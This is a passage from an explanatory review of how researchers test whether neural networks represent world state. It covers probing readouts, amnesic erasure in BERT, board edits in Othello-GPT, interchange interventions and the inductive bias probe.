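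If the last layer represented only the sum, no readout could give the correct difference more than 1 time in 56, or about 1.8%, because each sum arises from 56 of the pairs and those pairs all have different differences. A higher score means that the last layer kept more information about the two numbers than addition requires. Late in training, networks that had grokked gave consistently better subtraction readouts than networks that had not, and grokked networks also did better in a similar experiment on combining permutations.

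The comparison networks had also learned to add unseen pairs, so the result doesn't show that networks which understand addition carry over to subtraction better than networks which memorise it. The comparison networks learned without the long delay because the researchers had trained them differently. For one design, they used a learning rate 20 times higher, half as many passes through the data and more training examples. Any of these changes could affect how much information the last layer keeps. Chou and colleagues show the accuracies only in a chart, call the finding preliminary and leave its mechanism to future work.

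### Physics in video generators

The same problems affect a recent claim about much larger networks. Diffusion video generators learn to turn noise into a realistic clip by removing the noise in small steps. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) asked whether such networks represent physics even when their videos violate it. They ran three generators backwards from real clips towards noise, recorded the activations along the way and fitted linear readouts to tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen.

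Readouts from the best generator, WAN-1.3B, were right 81.27% of the time, averaged over two benchmarks, compared with 71.36% for V-JEPA 2. This is surprising because V-JEPA networks learn by predicting missing parts of a video in their own internal representation, a method many researchers expect to favour physical structure. In a separate test, readouts from all three generators recovered a thrown ball's starting position almost perfectly, and its starting velocity with an R² between 0.88 and 0.99.

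The main figures average over all of a network's layers, so they don't compare the best layer of each network. More importantly, Esmati and colleagues report no untrained baseline and no control task. They fitted a linear readout to the compressed video that the generator receives, and it scored 50%, which is chance. They infer that the generator constructs the physical signal itself. But the generator's activations are computed from the compressed video, so the video must already contain the information, and the two-bit example shows that a random layer can make information linearly readable when it wasn't before. Their inference would be sound if an untrained generator also scored 50%, but such a generator might score 70%.

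One of their results counts against the simplest version of this worry. When they ran the generator backwards in 20 steps instead of 100, they could still reconstruct the clip with only a mild loss of quality, but the readout's accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.57. The score therefore depends on feeding the network the kind of half-noisy video it was trained on. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) reports that readouts of physical quantities from video generators still work when the background, the viewpoint, or the shape and number of objects change, so they probably don't rely on the details of particular scenes.

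The generators' lead over V-JEPA is less certain. On IntPhys 2, a harder benchmark with realistic scenes and moving cameras, Esmati and colleagues found that the two kinds of network scored about the same, all between about 55% and 68%. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* that the ranking depends on the readout. They compared a linear readout of activations averaged over the clip with an attentive readout, a small transformer that receives the activations for each part of the clip separately. VideoMAE, the third network in the table, learns by filling in hidden parts of videos.

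| Network | Video pairs, linear (%) | Video pairs, attentive (%) | IntPhys 2, linear (%) | IntPhys 2, attentive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video (generator) | 50.2 | 83.0 | 49.7 | 48.4 |
| V-JEPA | 47.5 | 95.0 | 48.4 | 64.7 |
| VideoMAE | 35.8 | 91.9 | 31.4 | 73.9 |

On the video pairs, a network gets credit for two similar clips only if the readout judges both correctly, so random guessing would score 25%. An IntPhys 2 scene counts only if both physically possible clips rank above both impossible ones, which would happen by chance one time in six. The generator leads this group on both benchmarks with a linear readout but comes last on both with an attentive one. Switching from the linear to the attentive readout also moves VideoMAE from last to first on IntPhys 2.

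Neither ranking is the true one. The attentive readout can do more computation than the linear one, so part of its success may come from the readout rather than the network. It also receives more information, because the linear readout's input is averaged over the clip. Averaging discards the order of events, which is often what makes an event impossible. Punzo and colleagues conclude that how accessible physical information appears depends more on the benchmark and the readout than on how the network was trained. So it is too strong to say that generators represent physics better than V-JEPA. On some benchmarks, a linear readout does better with the generators' averaged activations than with V-JEPA's.

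### What success and failure establish

*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) describes a linear readout as measuring what a fixed readout can decode, which may differ from what the network contains or uses. Any stronger conclusion depends on the checks the readout has passed. Suppose a linear readout of the walker network scores 99% on odd-or-even, while a readout of an untrained network scores 60%, as does a readout for parity under a well-chosen alternative meaning of the moves. It would then be reasonable to say that training gave the layer being read a usable distinction between odd and even positions.

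The readout still doesn't show that the layer holds the walker's position, because a layer that recorded only "odd" or "even" would pass just as well. A successful readout rules out only the coarser representations that would have made it fail. An average score can hide even which ones those are, as Network B's 77% did, so researchers should also report accuracy for each state. However high the score, the rest of the network may not use the information the readout finds, and only an intervention can test whether it does.

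A failed readout usually shows less. The information may be in another layer, as it was in Shai and colleagues' transformers, or in a form that the readout can't use, or the readout may have had too few examples. The same doubt applies to attempts to read forces out of networks trained on orbits. A failure is more informative if larger readouts also fail at every layer, or if the same readout, with as many examples, succeeds on an untrained network, because then training must have made the answer harder to reach. But to prove that the information is gone, an experimenter would have to find inputs with different answers and exactly the same activations. Trained networks rarely produce identical activations for different inputs, and a real version of Network B would probably keep some faint trace of the difference between positions 2 and 3, which a large enough readout might pick up.

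## Do causal interventions show that the network uses what was read out?

A successful readout does not show that the rest of the network uses the information. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's 2025 paper on world models describes the simplest case in which the information goes unused. One half of a layer's activations holds a model of the world, and the later layers take input only from the other half. Editing the first half would then not change the output.

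### Information that training did not require

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task, and the others on equally large samples in which tense varied. They then fitted readouts for tense on sentences where guessing would score 50%.

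The two kinds of network gave almost the same results. In one design, the readout scored 82.8% when tense had been useless in training and 82.9% when it might have helped. Ravichander and colleagues repeated this with four designs and with two other properties, whether the subject was singular or plural and whether the object was. The gap never exceeded 2.7 percentage points.

Most of the information about tense came from the word embeddings the networks started with, and training did not remove it. These embeddings are lists of numbers for each word, produced by earlier training on other text. When the researchers used random embeddings instead, the tense readout for the same design fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. The filter for past-tense sentences agreed with the benchmark's own labels only 89% of the time, but errors at that rate are unlikely to explain such similar scores.

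### Erasing a property

If a network relies on a property, removing it should make the network worse at its source task. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) use the readout itself to remove the property. They fit a linear readout, whose weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction w in the space of activations. They then replace each activation pattern h by h − (w·h)w, which has no component along w. Another linear readout may still find the property along a different direction, so they fit a new one, remove its direction as well, and repeat until no linear readout beats always guessing the most common answer by more than one percentage point. They then run the rest of the network on the modified activations.

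They applied this to the last layer of BERT, a language network that learns by filling in hidden words. In the runs below, the words were visible, and BERT named them correctly about 94% of the time before any erasure. The last column shows a control that removes the same number of random directions.

| Erased property | Directions removed | Readout before erasure (%) | Words correct after erasure (%) | Words correct, random directions (%) |
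|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 kinds) | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 kinds) | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The coarser part-of-speech tags give the clearest positive result, because erasing them did far more damage than removing random directions. The result for grammatical role is hard to interpret, because erasing it meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which ruins the model whichever directions are chosen. Phrase boundaries were easy to read out, but erasing them did no harm. Across the six properties, readout accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage from erasure.

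That doesn't prove that BERT ignores phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues suspect that earlier layers had already used them. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while erasing random directions lowered it by 0.4. The procedure also removes only what a linear readout can find, so later layers might still use the property in another form.

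Erasure can also make a network appear to use a property that it doesn't use. Suppose Network A's final representation is a single number, the walker's position from 1 to 5. A linear readout can't separate odd from even, but it can output "odd" at 1 and "even" everywhere else. This is right 62% of the time, compared with 54% for always outputting "odd", so the procedure would remove the number. A could then no longer predict the legal moves, which would look like evidence that it had relied on whether the position was odd or even.

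Elazar and colleagues use a second control that would catch this mistake. They give the erased property back to the network as an explicit label, then retrain the output step. In the walker example, the label "odd" or "even" alone would not restore the legal moves. In BERT, the label for the coarser parts of speech fully restored performance, but the label for grammatical role brought it back only to 73.8%, so erasing grammatical role must have removed other information too.

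### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

An experimenter can also change a property to a different value, rather than delete it, and predict exactly how the output should change. The best-known example uses Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour several times, so its current colour depends on many earlier moves.

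Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary symbols, and nothing in the input showed which squares were neighbours. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a version trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

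They then fitted readouts to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear readouts misclassified at least 20.4% of squares. A readout with one hidden layer cut the error to 1.7%, compared with more than 25% on an untrained network.

To edit the board, they chose a square and a new state for it, such as turning a white disc black. They calculated how each activation affected the readout's error on the altered board, and moved the activations in small steps that reduced this error:

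x ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here x is the list of activations after the latest move, p is the readout, B′ is the altered board, L is the error and α is the step size. They made this change at the fourth layer, let the network compute the next layer, edited that layer too, and continued in this way to the eighth. One edit was not enough, because attention brings in unedited information from earlier moves. In one example, after they changed a square's colour in the fifth layer, the readout of the sixth showed the original colour again.

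If N moves are legal on the altered board, the network's N highest-ranked moves should be exactly those. The researchers counted each illegal move in that list and each legal move missing from it as an error.

| Altered boards | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 that legal play cannot reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Errors come in pairs, because every illegal move in a list of N takes the place of a legal one. The averages therefore mean that at least 94% of the reachable boards and 97% of the unreachable ones had no errors. The unreachable boards are the stronger evidence because no legal game leads to them, so the network could not have learned their legal moves from examples of them.

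The same edits can show which squares a prediction depends on. Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed one square at a time and recorded how much the probability of the top move fell. In the network trained on random games, the important squares were almost always those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about good play.

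### Mine or yours

Linear readouts had done poorly, so Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in an essentially nonlinear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the problem was the choice of labels. When they labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move, a linear readout of the same network reached 99.6% accuracy.

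Converting between the two descriptions requires knowing only whose turn it is. If black is to move, "mine" means black, and if white is to move, it means white. Working out a piece's colour from "mine" and the turn therefore means telling whether two bits differ, which no linear rule can do. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) remeasured the released network and concluded that its linear score of about 75% for black and white requires no information about colour. About 53% of the squares are empty, so a readout that always identified the empty squares and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 76%.

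The new labels also made the edits simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned an opponent's disc into the player's own by adding a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activations at every layer. The edit left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc from the represented board and left 0.02 errors.

Something besides the board representation also helps determine the output. From about halfway through the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use a shortcut late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. Edits to the board representation still worked at that stage, with 0.112 errors against 1.988, so the network seems to use the shortcut alongside the board representation.

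Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found layers where the board was easy to read out but editing it didn't change the network's predictions. They edited the activations after one move to represent the board after a different move from the same position, then checked whether the predictions changed to match. In an eight-layer network, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, although the readout there was 99.5% accurate. By then, the network had probably finished using the board to work out the legal moves.

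They also trained a one-layer network, which predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. The board could be read linearly from its activations, but the edits again had no effect. This may be partly because of where they made the edit. If only a weighted sum follows the edited activations, the network can't compute which moves are legal on the new board. It might still have used board information inside its one layer.

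Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found similar board features in all of them. They call this considerably stronger evidence for a world model than earlier work provided. It is stronger evidence that different networks learn to represent the board, but it doesn't show that they use those representations.

A successful edit also doesn't show that the network uses the exact direction that was edited. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied networks trained on games with different rules and found that a readout fitted to boards under one set of rules could steer boards under another almost as well as the matching readout, even though the weights of the two readouts were sometimes only moderately similar. An edit needs to have enough effect along the directions that later layers use, and edits along many different directions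 can have that effect.

### Swapping activations between inputs

The third kind of intervention takes the new value from another input. In an interchange intervention, which Geiger and colleagues developed in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), the experimenter runs the network on a base input and a source input, then replaces part of the activations in the base run with the same part from the source run. If the base walk ends at position 2, the source walk ends at position 1, and the transplanted part holds the position, then the network's output should no longer include "left" as a legal move.

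Choosing which part of a layer to copy is difficult. Copying the whole layer would transfer everything it holds about the source walk, so a successful swap would not show that the network uses position in particular. Geiger and colleagues later developed Distributed Alignment Search, which adjusts a direction until swaps along it have the predicted effect.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, compared directions found in this way with directions from readouts. In one experiment, they gave the language model Llama-2-7B a person's name followed by "was born in 19" and recorded which decade it predicted. They then changed the activations along a direction v to match those of someone born in another decade:

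Δa = (v·a_source − v·a_base) v

They also tested the small transformer in which Shai and colleagues had found the arrangement of belief states. Shai and colleagues had not checked whether the network used the directions their readout found. The errors in the table are mean squared errors, so they can't be compared between the two networks.

| Network and direction | Readout error | Output error after the edit |
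|---|---|---|
| Belief states, ordinary readout | 0.000095 | 0.214 |
| Belief states, penalised readout | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Belief states, search by swapping | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |
| Birth decade, ordinary readout | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Birth decade, penalised readout | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Birth decade, search by swapping | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The most accurate readouts were useless for editing. For birth decades, the error without any edit is 13.7. The penalised readouts, which were trained with an extra term that discourages large weights, predicted less accurately but gave directions that worked for editing.

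Emneby and colleagues explain the difference with a formula for the weight a readout gives to each principal direction of the activations, where λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples:

weight = covariance with the answer / (variance + λ/n)

Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 1 with the answer, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. An ordinary readout gives them weights of 1 and 10, so the edit mostly moves the activations along the second direction, in which they hardly vary and which the network may not use. If λ/n is 1, the weights become 0.5 and about 0.001.

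A failed edit can therefore mean that the readout found the wrong direction, not that the network ignores the information. Emneby and colleagues chose the λ that made the edits work best, so the good results are partly due to selection. But they chose from only about a dozen readouts, none fitted to the effects of edits. Even the best birth-decade edits removed only about half of the error.

Swaps can also show when information becomes usable. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, gave language models examples of a task such as finding antonyms. A readout could identify the task from activations throughout the prompt. But when the researchers transplanted activations into a prompt without examples, the model usually performed the task only if the activations came from the colon just before an answer. Tasks that involved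 counting transferred badly even from that colon.

### What the source task's output cannot confirm

An edit that moves the walker from position 2 to 3 should leave the legal moves unchanged, so checking those moves can't confirm that the edit worked, even though the odd-or-even query depends on the difference between the two positions. Likewise, in Othello, if changing a disc's colour doesn't alter the legal moves, the score is perfect whether or not the edit worked.

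One way to avoid this problem is to let the walk continue, since one more "left" from positions 2 and 3 leads to positions with different legal moves. A recurrent network's predictions should show this difference if the edit changed the position in its hidden state. The test is less reliable in a transformer, because the network can recompute the position from the original moves and override the edit.

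Another way is to choose a source output that depends on more than legality. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) did this with the taxi network that Vafa and colleagues had trained on random walks through Manhattan. Each ride's input includes its destination. Beckmann and colleagues found pairs of intersections that were both one move from the destination but needed different moves to reach it. For each intersection, they averaged the activations of rides passing through it and subtracted the overall average. To edit the network, they subtracted the vector for the taxi's real intersection and added the vector for the other one in the pair.

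In 93.0% of 200 test scenes, the network then chose the move that led from the new intersection to the destination. It never did so without the edit, and it did so in 8.0% of scenes when the edit used the vector of a random intersection. Two intersections with the same legal moves can require different moves to reach a destination, so this test can detect a change that a list of legal moves would miss. As in the work of Emneby and colleagues, edits based on an accurate readout did not always work. A linear readout identified the taxi's intersection with up to 98.1% accuracy, but edits along its directions worked in at most 59.0% of scenes.

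The network partly groups intersections as Network B groups positions. For 91% of intersections, the vector was closer to the average for intersections with the same legal moves than to the average for those with any other set of legal moves. The source task rewards this grouping, but the vectors within a group remained distinct enough to identify almost every intersection.

These edits also affect how to interpret the impossible street maps that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the network's output. Beckmann and colleagues argue that the network has a good internal map but sometimes loses track of its position, especially on long rides that are still far from their destination. When they strengthened the vector for the correct intersection after every move, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on rides with forced detours rose from 63.1%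 to 71.9%. Because the edit supplies the correct position, it shows that the later layers can use the position but not that the network could have found it unaided. However, even without the edit, a readout could identify the position 99% of the time on rides without detours. Beckmann and colleagues' argument also covers only networks trained on random walks. In one trained on shortest routes, the researchers could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections.

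A stronger design would measure the effect of the same edit on both tasks. The experimenter would fit an odd-or-even readout at a late layer on ordinary walks, freeze it, and then edit the position at an earlier layer.

| Edit | Legal moves | Odd-or-even readout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | "left" drops off | changes to odd |
| 2 to 3 | no change | changes to odd |
| 2 to 4 | no change | no change |
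| Random edit of the same size | no change | no change |

If all four predictions held, the network's legal moves and the answer to the query would depend on the same stored position. Network B's final layer would fail on the second row. The experimenter would have to find the editing directions without using the odd-or-even readout, since an edit designed to change that readout would prove little. In a transformer, each layer adds its result to what it received, so an edit can pass unchanged to a later layer. The readout there may detect the edit itself and not anything the network computed from it. A better test would feed in another move after the edit and read the answer at that move.

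Beckmann and colleagues come close to testing one edit against a separate query. They inserted an intersection's vector, fed in a legal move, and measured which intersection's vector grew most afterwards. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of the streets they tested and in the top five for 93.3%. So the network often updates the edited position as the street map requires. But they tested this separately from the edit's effect on the next move, and they read out the position instead of the answer to a new task. Li, Hopkins and colleagues measured the effects of their edits on both the predicted moves and readouts of later layers, but those readouts were for the board they had just edited, not for a separate query.

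*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) compares networks that solve a cube puzzle, some of which were first trained to model the cube's state. Edits that replaced one state with another were more likely to produce a good move for the new state in the networks with this earlier training. This suggests that those networks relied more on the state, although the edit and the output concern the same task.

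### Edits that work for the wrong reason

Even an edit with exactly the predicted effect may not reveal how the network normally works. Makelov and colleagues (2023) warn in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that an edit can activate an otherwise unused route through the network, and Emneby and colleagues also note this.

Suppose activation u is 1 when the walker is at position 1 and 0 when it is at position 2, but no later layer uses u. Another activation, d, is always 0 in normal runs, but a later layer would remove "left" from the legal moves if d rose above 0. The network normally computes the legal moves from other activations. An experimenter takes a base run with (u, d) = (0, 0) and a source run with (1, 0), then replaces the base run's component along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2 with the source run's. This changes the base run's values to (½, ½). Because d is now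 above 0, "left" disappears as the experimenter predicted, even though the network never uses u and d carries no information about position in normal runs.

Emneby and colleagues say they limited this risk by copying only values that the source run had produced. That precaution is not enough in the example, because the value along v comes from a real run but the combined activations (½, ½) never occur in one. Editing u and d separately would expose the problem, since changing u has no effect and d has the same value in both runs. Their comparison of methods offers better protection. A penalised readout would give d no weight, because d never varies and so can't help predict the position. When such a readout and a search by swapping find similar directions, as they did in both networks Emneby and colleagues tested, this kind of illusion is less likely.

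Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that a sound explanation can also count as an illusion under the definition used by Makelov and colleagues. For example, a network might encode the position along two directions, only one of which affects the next layer. Swapping the values along both would include a change that has no effect on that layer, but the swap would still correctly show how the position affects the output. So the definition alone can't determine whether an edit is misleading, and the experimenter has to check whether the pathway the edit activates also operates in normal runs.

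Grant and colleagues (2025) raise the more general concern that edits can create activations the network never produces on its own. The size of an edit also matters. In the taxi network, 93.0% of edits worked with the best settings, but only 49.0% did when the researchers added the new position less strongly and subtracted the old one twice as strongly. Unnatural activations are a smaller concern for Othello than they might seem, because an edit that merely disrupted the network would be very unlikely to produce the right legal moves on nearly all of 2,000 altered boards. The success of these edits is good evidence that later layers can read a board from the activations and apply the rules to it. It is weaker evidence that they do so in every ordinary game, especially near the end, when the network may use a shortcut.

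Sutter and colleagues (2025) show that sufficiently flexible mappings can match a network to almost any algorithm. In the walker example, suppose an early layer holds only a copy of the list of moves. A flexible mapping could work out the position from that list, change it from 2 to 1, and replace the list with one that ends at 1. The rest of the network would then output the legal moves from 1. Every such edit would succeed, even though the layer never computed a position. The mapping would have computed the position itself, just as a powerful readout can compute an answer that the network did not.

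The usual remedy is to allow only simple mappings, such as a change along one direction. This rules out the trick with the list, but the experimenter must also know what to look for. In Othello-GPT, anyone who allowed only linear edits and described the discs as black or white would have missed a representation that was in fact linear.

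## What does fine-tuning on a new task reveal?

Readouts and edits both depend on a guess about how a network stores the state, and that guess can be wrong. The guess that Othello-GPT stores discs as black or white, for example, was wrong. Vafa and colleagues avoid such guesses in their inductive bias probe by specifying only which inputs share a state. They then fine-tune the network on a new task and test how it generalizes to other inputs. Describing the discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white would not change the result, because two games that lead to the same board under one description also do so under the other.

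### Why a few examples are enough

The idea comes from the no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert published in 1996. Suppose a learner knows the labels, each 0 or 1, of 100 walks and has to label one more. Half of the functions that fit the known labels give the new walk a 0, and half give it a 1. If every function is equally likely, no method of guessing beats any other. A learner can do better only on the kinds of function that its inductive bias favours.

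A world model also narrows the range of functions a network learns in fine-tuning. If two walks end at position 2 and two end at position 3, there are 16 ways to label the four walks with 0s and 1s, but only four of these give the same label to walks that end in the same place. A network that has learned the walker's position should produce one of those four labelings.

Vafa and colleagues therefore treat a trained network as a learning method rather than a fixed function. Fine-tuning it on a dataset D produces a new function, m̂_D. To run the probe on the walker, they give each position a random label, 0 or 1, then draw 100 walks and label each one by its final position. They fine-tune the network on these examples and record its predictions for other walks. They repeat this from the original network, with new labels and new walks, until they have 100 fine-tuned versions. They then check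 which inputs the network treats alike. They don't mark the predictions as right or wrong because, in general, a state may be missing from the 100 examples, in which case either label would fit.

### Two scores, worked by hand

The first score, R-IB, measures whether the network respects the state by giving the same prediction to inputs that share one. The second, D-IB, measures whether it distinguishes inputs that don't:

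R-IB = share of same-state comparisons, φ(x) = φ(x′), in which m̂_D(x) = m̂_D(x′)

D-IB = 1 − share of different-state comparisons, φ(x) ≠ φ(x′), in which m̂_D(x) = m̂_D(x′)

Both shares run over all the datasets and all the relevant pairs of inputs. Suppose a network makes these predictions after fine-tuning on four datasets:

| Dataset | right (ends at 2) | stay, right (ends at 2) | right, right (ends at 3) | right, stay, right (ends at 3) |
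|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Two pairs of walks share a position, which makes eight comparisons over four datasets. The predictions match in six of them and differ once in dataset 3 and once in dataset 4, so R-IB is 6/8, or 0.75. Four pairs have different positions, which makes 16 comparisons. The predictions match in eight of them (none in dataset 1, all four in dataset 2, and two each in datasets 3 and 4), so D-IB is 1 − 8/16, or 0.5.

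A perfect network would also average 0.5 on D-IB, because the labels for positions 2 and 3 are separate coin flips and should match half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They give no formula, but with two equally likely labels the natural choice is to double D-IB, and to double R-IB and subtract 1. The example would then score 0.5 on R-IB and 1 on D-IB.

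Neither score is very informative alone. A network that always predicts 0 gets a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of 0, while one that labels every walk at random gets the reverse. Adding the two rescaled scores and subtracting 1 gives a rough combined score, which is 0 for both of these networks and 1 for a perfect one. Vafa and colleagues don't use this combined score, but it makes their tables easier to read.

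### The walker

The researchers tested five designs: the RNN, the LSTM, Mamba, Mamba-2 and the transformer. The RNN and the LSTM are recurrent networks, and the LSTM has extra machinery for keeping information over long sequences. Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer designs that also carry a fixed-size summary forward. In the table below, "untrained" means a randomly initialised network of the same design, fine-tuned on the same small datasets.

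| Five positions | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained | Combined, untrained | Combined, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.346 | 0.574 | 0.749 | 0.803 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| LSTM | 0.456 | 0.782 | 0.718 | 0.921 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Transformer | 0.268 | 0.483 | 0.742 | 0.677 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Mamba | 0.260 | 0.571 | 0.771 | 0.866 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 | 0.617 | 0.785 | 0.864 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

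Training on legal moves helped every design, but by very different amounts. If the natural rescaling is the right one, the trained LSTM gave the same label to two walks 89% of the time when they ended at the same position and 54% of the time when they ended at different positions. The ideal figures are 100% and 50%. The trained transformer's figures were 74% and 66%, so it hardly used the position.

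This failure is striking because the task is easy for a network that already tracks the position. A hundred random walks will nearly always include several that end at each of the five positions, so such a network only has to learn five labels. The ranking also fits the earlier argument about architecture, since the four designs that carry a fixed-size summary forward did better than the transformer.

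Chang told MIT that networks have a fairly good inductive bias towards the true state when the line has two or three positions, but diverge from it as the number grows. Lines that short are a poor test of whether a network has learned the state or only the legal moves, because each position allows a different set of moves. Four is the smallest number of positions at which a network can merge positions and still predict the legal moves perfectly, because the two middle positions both allow all three moves.

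### Othello

The researchers trained the same five designs on 20 million Othello games. The models' top predictions were legal moves 99.2% to 99.9% of the time. Here the state is the whole board, and each board gets its own random label.

| Othello | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained | Combined, untrained | Combined, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
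| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks do not use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks. They also write that every network did worse on the board than on the walker. This is true of D-IB, but four of the five networks did better on R-IB.

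Training left the transformer's R-IB almost unchanged and lowered its D-IB from 0.843 to 0.624, so the untrained transformer has the best combined score of all ten networks. A randomly initialised network has not learned the rules of Othello, so its high score must have some other cause.

The choice of inputs suggests an explanation for the untrained transformer's score. In ordinary games, two sequences that lead to the same board nearly always contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could score well just by tracking which squares had been used. To prevent this, the researchers took 210 ten-move openings that are all reorderings of one another. But the test also includes the shorter beginnings of these openings, for 2,100 sequences in all, and those contain different sets of moves. Two sequences that lead to the same board must fill the same squares, so a network that tracked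 only which squares were full would get a perfect R-IB. Its D-IB would fall only because of boards with the same squares full but different colours. An untrained transformer mixes information from all the earlier moves, so it may behave much like such a network. Vafa and colleagues don't test this explanation. Until someone does, the untrained score is a poor standard for judging whether a network has learned the board.

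A second problem is that a trained network could have a low D-IB either because it represents the board poorly or because it has a good representation that makes similar boards similar. Each board has its own random label, so the ideal network treats two boards that differ by one disc as unrelated. A network that stored the board square by square would probably extend a label from one board to others that look like it, which is sensible for most real questions about a board but lowers D-IB. The general form of the probe can allow for this by limiting which functions of the state count as reasonable, but the Othello experiment allowed all of them.

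The scores also depend on how much new data the network gets. With 10 examples, the trained transformer scored 0.862 on R-IB and 0.363 on D-IB, which means it often predicted the same label for everything. With 500 examples, it scored 0.578 and 0.853. The number of training steps affected the transformer's scores much less. Scores from tests with different numbers of examples are therefore not comparable, and no single pair of scores fully describes a network's inductive bias.

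### Merging states that have the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that instead of extrapolating by state, the networks merge boards with the same legal next moves, a coarsening that the source task rewards. To test this, they split D-IB into two parts. The first compares inputs with different states but the same legal next moves, and the second compares inputs that differ in both. A network that merges states with the same legal moves should score lower on the first part.

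| Trained network | Walker, same legal moves | Walker, different legal moves | Othello, same legal moves | Othello, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.740 | 0.844 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.873 | 0.952 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.626 | 0.710 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.764 | 0.933 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.778 | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

All ten differences go in the expected direction, and the researchers report that all are statistically significant, but they are differences of degree. Network B would score 0 in the walker's first column because it cannot distinguish positions 2, 3 and 4, while the trained LSTM scores 0.873. Real networks show some of B's grouping but still distinguish the positions that B merges. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in the taxi network, where intersections were grouped by their legal moves but remained distinct.

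On the walker, the pattern may also have a simpler cause, which is that positions with the same legal moves are close together. The three such pairs (2 and 3, 3 and 4, 2 and 4) are 1.3 steps apart on average, while the seven pairs with different legal moves are 2.3 steps apart. A network that merely confused neighbouring positions would show the same gap, even if legal moves had no effect of their own. Comparing positions 2 and 4 with positions 1 and 3 would help to separate the explanations, since both pairs are two steps apart but only 2 and 4 have the same legal moves. In Othello, boards with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common than boards chosen at random. An untrained baseline would show how much of the gap comes from such similarity, but the published comparison covers only trained networks.

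Another experiment gives more direct support. The researchers trained networks on a million games and then fine-tuned them to predict the board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, it often had the same legal moves as the true board. In one example, the network got several discs wrong, but none of the errors affected which moves were legal. Random errors would change the legal moves more often, which suggests that the networks had recovered just enough of the board for the source task.

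### Transfer to three board tasks

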